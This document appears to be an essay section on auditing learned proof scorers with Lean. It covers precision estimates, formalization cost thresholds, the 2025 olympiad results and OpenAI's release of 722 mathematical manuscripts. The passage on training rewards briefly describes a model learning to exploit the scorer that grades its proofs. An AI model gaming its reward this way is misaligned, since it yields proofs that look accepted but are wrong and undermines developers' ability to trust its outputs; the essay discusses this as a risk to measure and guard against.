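Formal checks can also measure how reliable a scorer is. Someone who accepts thousands of prose proofs by score can try to check a random sample of them in Lean. The check has to follow the written argument, with its intermediate claims fixed in advance, so the translator can't repair a flawed proof.

Each formal check confirms the proof, finds a real error, or leaves it unresolved. An error counts as real only if there is evidence beyond a failure to compile, such as a counterexample to a step. The simplest estimate of the scorer's precision ignores the unresolved proofs and can be badly wrong.

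Lean can settle proofs more easily in some subjects than in others. For HERMES, Ospanov and colleagues sorted samples of 50 proved and 50 unresolved steps from MATH-500 by topic. Geometry accounted for 1 of the proved steps and 16 of the unresolved ones, while equations and polynomials accounted for 21 and 7. Since the prover proved 87% of translated steps, these counts imply a success rate of about 95% for equations and polynomials and about 30% for geometry. The geometry figure is very rough because it rests on a single proved step, but a lower rate for geometry is consistent with Mathlib's coverage, which includes about ten times as many entries for algebra as for geometry.

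Suppose an audit samples 1,000 accepted proofs, half in algebra and half in geometry, and Lean can settle them at these two rates. The numbers of incorrect proofs are invented:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs in the sample | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Incorrect proofs among them | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Proofs that Lean settles | 475 | 150 | 625 |
| Incorrect proofs among those settled | 19 | 30 | 49 |

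The true precision is 88%. Among the settled proofs, only 49 of 625 are incorrect, which suggests a precision of 92%. This estimate is too high because three-quarters of the settled proofs are in algebra, where the scorer makes fewer mistakes. The error rate is 4% in algebra and 20% in the other subject, so weighting the two equally gives an error rate of 12%, which matches the true precision.

The weighting works here because, within each subject, Lean settles correct and incorrect proofs equally often. In practice, incorrect proofs are probably harder to settle, because someone has to show that the error is in the mathematics and not in the translation, whereas a correct proof needs a translation that compiles. Suppose that in geometry Lean confirms 120 of the 400 correct proofs but finds a real error in only 5 of the 100 incorrect ones. The apparent error rate in geometry is then 5/125,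 or 4%. Algebra also has a rate of 4%, so the weighted estimate of the precision is 96%. The true figure is still 88%, but no one could tell that from the settled cases.

The calculation has to include the unresolved proofs. In this second case, Lean settles 600 proofs, finding 24 of them incorrect, and leaves 400 unresolved. The precision in the sample is therefore between 57.6%, if none of the unresolved proofs are correct, and 97.6%, if all of them are. Additional formal checks of the same kind would give a more exact estimate for the easy proofs but would not narrow this range.

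Human experts can narrow it by reading a random sample of the unresolved proofs. Suppose they read 100 of the 400 and find 24 incorrect. Scaled up, that makes 96 incorrect proofs among the unresolved ones, and the estimated error rate is

$$\frac{24+400\times\frac{24}{100}}{1000}=12\%.$$

Because the experts read only 100 full proofs, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 16%. This estimate is still much better than one based on the settled proofs alone, and it saves the experts from reading all 1,000 in full. They also have to confirm that the formal statements and fixed claims match the prose, because otherwise the settled cases aren't reliable.

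The unresolved cases matter even more when the target is very high precision. If an audit of 300 accepted proofs finds no errors, the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 99% on precision, but only if the audit has settled all 300. If 30 remain unresolved and nobody reads them, up to 10% of the sample could be incorrect.

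## Deciding whether a score is enough

An audit gives an error rate for accepted proofs. Whether that rate is low enough depends on what someone will do with the proofs and on what it would cost to check them in Lean instead. A score can reasonably stand in for a formal check under five conditions:

1. The use tolerates a known share of wrong proofs.
2. Someone has measured that share on similar proofs.
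3. Nobody has optimized the proofs against the scorer.
4. People can find mistakes later and undo their effects.
5. A formal check is unavailable, or costs more than the errors it would prevent.

### What breaks when a condition fails

A scorer that is wrong about one proof in ten is good enough for a mathematician choosing which ten of a hundred proofs to read first, because she will still read those proofs herself. But if an author cites a theorem whose proof has only been scored, he writes "by Theorem 3" without giving the probability that the theorem is wrong, so his readers take on a risk they haven't been told about.

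If the false acceptance rate was measured on different proofs from the ones being scored, such as an older model's, the real rate may be much higher. Measuring it on comparable proofs is especially hard in research, because experts would first have to grade a few hundred proofs of open problems, and grading a single one can take months.

Optimization includes training, as well as searching or revising until the scorer accepts a proof. The measured rate no longer applies to proofs produced in any of these ways, though a fresh expert judgement is still informative.

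To undo a mistake in a proof, someone has to look for it and there has to be a record of what relied on the proof. Without both, a wrong theorem can keep spreading, with no obvious limit to the harm. If a proof is so badly written that experts give up on it, its errors may stay hidden even though the text is public.

If a formal check is cheap, relying on the score means accepting a risk that a little money would remove. If no formal check is available, the score still isn't necessarily enough, because experts can read the proof or everyone can wait. When OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result in October 2026, Hindustan Times reported that it was keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced of the proof before releasing it. The drawback of waiting is that outsiders can't look for errors until the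 proof is released.

### When formalization pays for itself

The fifth condition is a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that an accepted proof is wrong, L the loss if someone relies on a wrong proof, and C the cost of formalizing one. Formalization leaves a smaller probability r of an error, mainly because the formal statement may not be the intended one. The expected costs are

$$\text{score alone: } pL, \qquad \text{formalization: } C + rL,$$

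so formalization is cheaper when

$$L > \frac{C}{p-r}.$$

Suppose that p = 5%, r = 0.5% and C = $2,000. These values are invented, and L could also be measured in months of work.

| Loss from relying on a wrong proof | Expected cost with the score alone | Expected cost with formalization |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | $2,005 |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $2,100 |
| $44,444 | $2,222 | $2,222 |
| $500,000 | $25,000 | $4,500 |

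Formalization is worth its cost when accepting a wrong proof would lose more than about $44,000. If formalization cost $200, that threshold would fall to about $4,400. At the original cost but with a better scorer (p = 1%), it would rise to $400,000. If p fell to 0.5%, formalization would never be worth its cost, because it would leave as much risk as the score does. Carefully reviewing the formal statement therefore makes the whole check more valuable.

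The formula assumes that every attempt at formalization succeeds or finds the error. Suppose attempts settle only 60% of proofs, correct and incorrect alike, and the user relies on the score for the rest. Formalization then costs the same but prevents only 60% as much loss, so it is worth the cost only if accepting an incorrect proof would lose more than $2,000/(0.6 × 0.045), or about $74,000. If incorrect proofs are harder to settle than correct ones, as they probably are, the threshold is higher.

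The result also depends on how accurately p is estimated. If experts read 60 accepted proofs and find 3 wrong, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 14%. The loss at which the decision changes could then be anywhere from about $15,000 to nearly $400,000. For losses in that range, reading more of the accepted proofs may be a better use of money than formalizing one of them.

### Results that rest on other results

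Mathematical results rarely stand alone. If a theorem depends on 20 others, each 95% reliable, and their failures are independent, the probability that all 20 hold is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36.$$

Formalizing ten of the 20, which raises their reliability to 99.5%, brings the probability that all 20 hold to only about 57%. For that probability to reach 95%, each would have to be about 99.74% reliable. By the rule of three, showing that a scorer's accepted proofs are that reliable would require experts to read nearly 1,200 of them, chosen at random, without finding an error.

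If the failures aren't independent, the probability that all 20 hold can be anywhere from zero to 95%, by the same reasoning as for the steps of a single proof.

L also grows when other papers build on a result. With the values used for the table, formalization is worth its cost once L reaches $44,000. A result whose failure would waste $10,000 of work is well below that on its own. If three other papers build on it and each would lose another $10,000, L rises to $40,000. A fourth raises it to $50,000, which is enough to justify formalization. Nobody knows at publication how many papers will follow, so a sensible policy is to accept some results provisionally and formalize them once other papers start to depend on them.

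### A training reward

A single wrong reward does almost no harm in training, and training needs far more judgements than experts can supply. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO): "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." A score is also much cheaper per proof.

That comparison leaves out the main risk in training, which is that the model learns to exploit the scorer because training optimizes its proofs for high scores. The developers could then lose the whole training run. If a run costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of ending this way, the expected loss is $100,000. Having experts grade 120 proofs partway through, at two and a half hours each and $100 an hour, costs $30,000. If that would catch the problem in time 80% of the time, it would reduce the expected loss by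 $80,000. So a score can serve as a reward if the developers keep measuring its errors and can go back to an earlier version of the model.

### Competition proofs

In 2025, an OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, writing their proofs in ordinary prose. Neither used Lean, according to Willison's weblog (2026). Three former medalists independently graded each of OpenAI's proofs and had to agree on the score, while the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's. OpenAI had declined the organizers' invitation to a formal version of the contest. A year earlier, people had translated the problems into a formal language by hand for Google DeepMind's entry.

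A score is a good way to choose which proof to submit when a system has many attempts and can submit only one. Search makes the score less reliable, but a poor choice does limited harm when someone competent reads the proof. Here, the graders will find the mistake, and the system loses at most seven points.

A Lean proof of the theorem wouldn't settle a grade, because the grade is for the written argument. The realistic alternative to a scorer is therefore a human grader. When there are only six proofs and a public claim depends on them, human grading is worth the expense. For thousands of practice solutions, a scorer with known error rates may be good enough, particularly if students can appeal. But students appeal low grades and seldom report undeserved high ones, so appeals correct false rejections and leave false acceptances in place. Finding the false acceptances requires regrading a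 random sample.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems during an evaluation, and that most of the results followed one fixed procedure, using on average the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions.

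The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and, in one case, updating a citation.

That left 719 manuscripts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in an article republished by Information Age (2026) that OpenAI's own count of these is 300. If each manuscript has one main result, the two figures agree, since 300 is about 42% of 719, and about 420 manuscripts have no Lean proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a slightly smaller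 share from a company representative, who said that about half the results were released without full verification.

It isn't clear how OpenAI checked the unformalized results. It said the results were at different stages of verification and warned that some unformalized ones could have problems, but the warning didn't include an error rate. It also isn't clear whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs. If they did, the Lean code can't have been a faithful translation of the invalid argument.

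Accounts differ even on who found the error. According to Fakti, OpenAI said an internal audit found it. A later Infobae report, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. This matters for the fourth condition, because errors that only OpenAI can find are much less likely to become known.

The withdrawal rate, three out of 722 or 0.4%, counts only errors that someone found within a day, so it doesn't measure the error rate either. All three withdrawals also go back to a single mistake. If 5% of the roughly 420 unformalized manuscripts were wrong, that would be about 21 manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, who also checked the Riemann hypothesis proof, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

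The way the results were selected could add to the risk. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. Suppose the model correctly solved 340 of the 4,000 problems, and a scorer with a 1% false acceptance rate judged its attempts at the other 3,660. The scorer would pass about 37 wrong solutions, roughly one in ten of everything accepted. OpenAI may have used much better checks, but outsiders can't tell. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would at least show how often the model succeeds.

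Some of the claims would also do a lot of damage if they were false and people accepted them. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which many results in theoretical computer science assume. If researchers accepted a wrong proof, they would treat those results as unconditional.

Finding mistakes in the manuscripts is slow work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. If he meant one of the 30, verification rates differ widely between fields, which the overall figure of 42% doesn't show. Lee writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would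 have rejected it.

Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and the response described it as "a serious hallucination". This is a plausibility score from a prompted model, and such a rejection is no more reliable than an acceptance would have been. Nobody has measured how often that model rejects correct proofs of open problems.

OpenAI has made mistakes easier to undo. It records corrections as new versions, keeps the earlier ones public, and has promised to withdraw manuscripts it can't repair. It calls the collection raw research data and says it will pay for workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand the results. Publishing early also lets many more people look for errors. But correcting a result in the repository doesn't correct other people's papers that already build on it.

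Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had recommended formalizing proofs as far as possible and stressed that its involvement didn't validate the results.

OpenAI had already done this on a smaller scale about two months earlier, when it released Lean proofs with all ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that the release names the Lean declaration for each of twelve main results, so a reader who wants to check the translation has twelve statements to read. For the Navier–Stokes result, the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalize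 and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. If that ratio were typical, formalizing and verifying a proof would add about a fifth to the time it takes to find one. But other subjects may be much harder for a model to formalize, and the Navier–Stokes code didn't match its paper.

A score isn't enough to justify building on the unformalized manuscripts. Others will cite the results without an error rate, nobody has published an error rate for comparable proofs, and a formal check is feasible for at least some of the manuscripts. A score could still help mathematicians choose which manuscripts to read or formalize first. A bad choice wastes some time, but whoever reads the manuscript will correct the mistake.

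### Judging the proof or the specification

Miranda argues that people should stop grading prose proofs altogether. In his view, judges are needed only because people can't audit long arguments line by line, and in mathematics a formal proof removes that need. He considers translating the statement the hard part of formalizing, since an agent can then use Lean's tactics to search for a proof, which Lean's kernel checks. A judge would only have to decide whether the formal statement, or specification, is the theorem that people meant.

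He applies this to QEDBench, the benchmark of expert-graded university proofs. He calls it careful work, but says that its more than 1,000 hours of expert grading went into checking proofs, which Lean does automatically. In an earlier post, *Asking the Right Question* (2026), he uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The proof is too long and intricate for most people to audit, but the statement is short, and someone who trusts Lean's kernel only has to check that the Lean version states the same theorem.

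One objection is that many subjects lack the definitions needed even to state a theorem formally. Miranda can reply that formalization is improving very fast. On a leaderboard of hard problems that Lean publishes, the top system had solved 45 in June 2026, and by September a different system had solved 264. The benchmark seems to have gained problems between those dates, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is clear.

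However, growing a formal library faster can mean relying on learned scorers again. Reservoir describes a collection of 129 Lean projects, with about 900,000 lines, that replaces Mathlib's demanding human review with automatic style checks and the judgement of language models. Checking that the definitions mean what they should therefore relies partly on learned scorers, as it does for Meta's translated textbooks.

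Another objection to formal checking is its cost. Running the kernel costs almost nothing, but producing a formal proof for it to check costs more. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) gives some support to both sides. A simple agent that alternated between writing Lean and checking it could reproduce the study's successes on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but at a higher cost on the hardest ones. Miranda answers that expert reading is expensive too and can't keep up with the number of proofs that models now write. C is falling, which strengthens his case in the cost comparison.

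There is good evidence for the claim that the formal statement is the bottleneck. Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, discusses a test in which models tried to prove or disprove 492 conjectures about integer sequences. An AI system had translated the conjectures into Lean some months earlier, and he used its translations without checking them further. He warns that if a model settles a difficult conjecture for about a dollar, the formal statement may well be wrong. This warning sign is useful and easy to apply, but it misses mistranslated statements that are hard to settle.

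Miranda's argument doesn't overcome the objection that people often want to know whether a written argument is valid. A Lean proof of the theorem doesn't settle that, as the odd-numbers proof showed. Most theorems in a university course are already known to be true, so a grader has to judge the argument. Miranda's strongest reply is that models could write in Lean from the start, leaving no prose to grade. That would work for models that only need to establish theorems, but not for students or anyone who wants to learn from the proof.

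He concedes part of this. In the earlier post he agrees with colleagues who worry about confidence without understanding, and says that people must still understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. That understanding is enough for someone who only wants to use a theorem. Mathematicians usually want to understand the method as well, and the Riemann hypothesis now has a verified proof that doesn't present its method in a readable form.

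Once Lean has verified a theorem and experts have approved its statement, a mistake in the written explanation does less harm. It can confuse a reader or teach a faulty method, but it can't invalidate results that use the theorem. In the invented figures above, L might fall from $500,000 to $10,000, too little to justify checking the explanation in Lean as well. A scorer with a 5% error rate, or a modular check like Pseudo-Formalization, could then be enough for the explanation, though not for the theorem.
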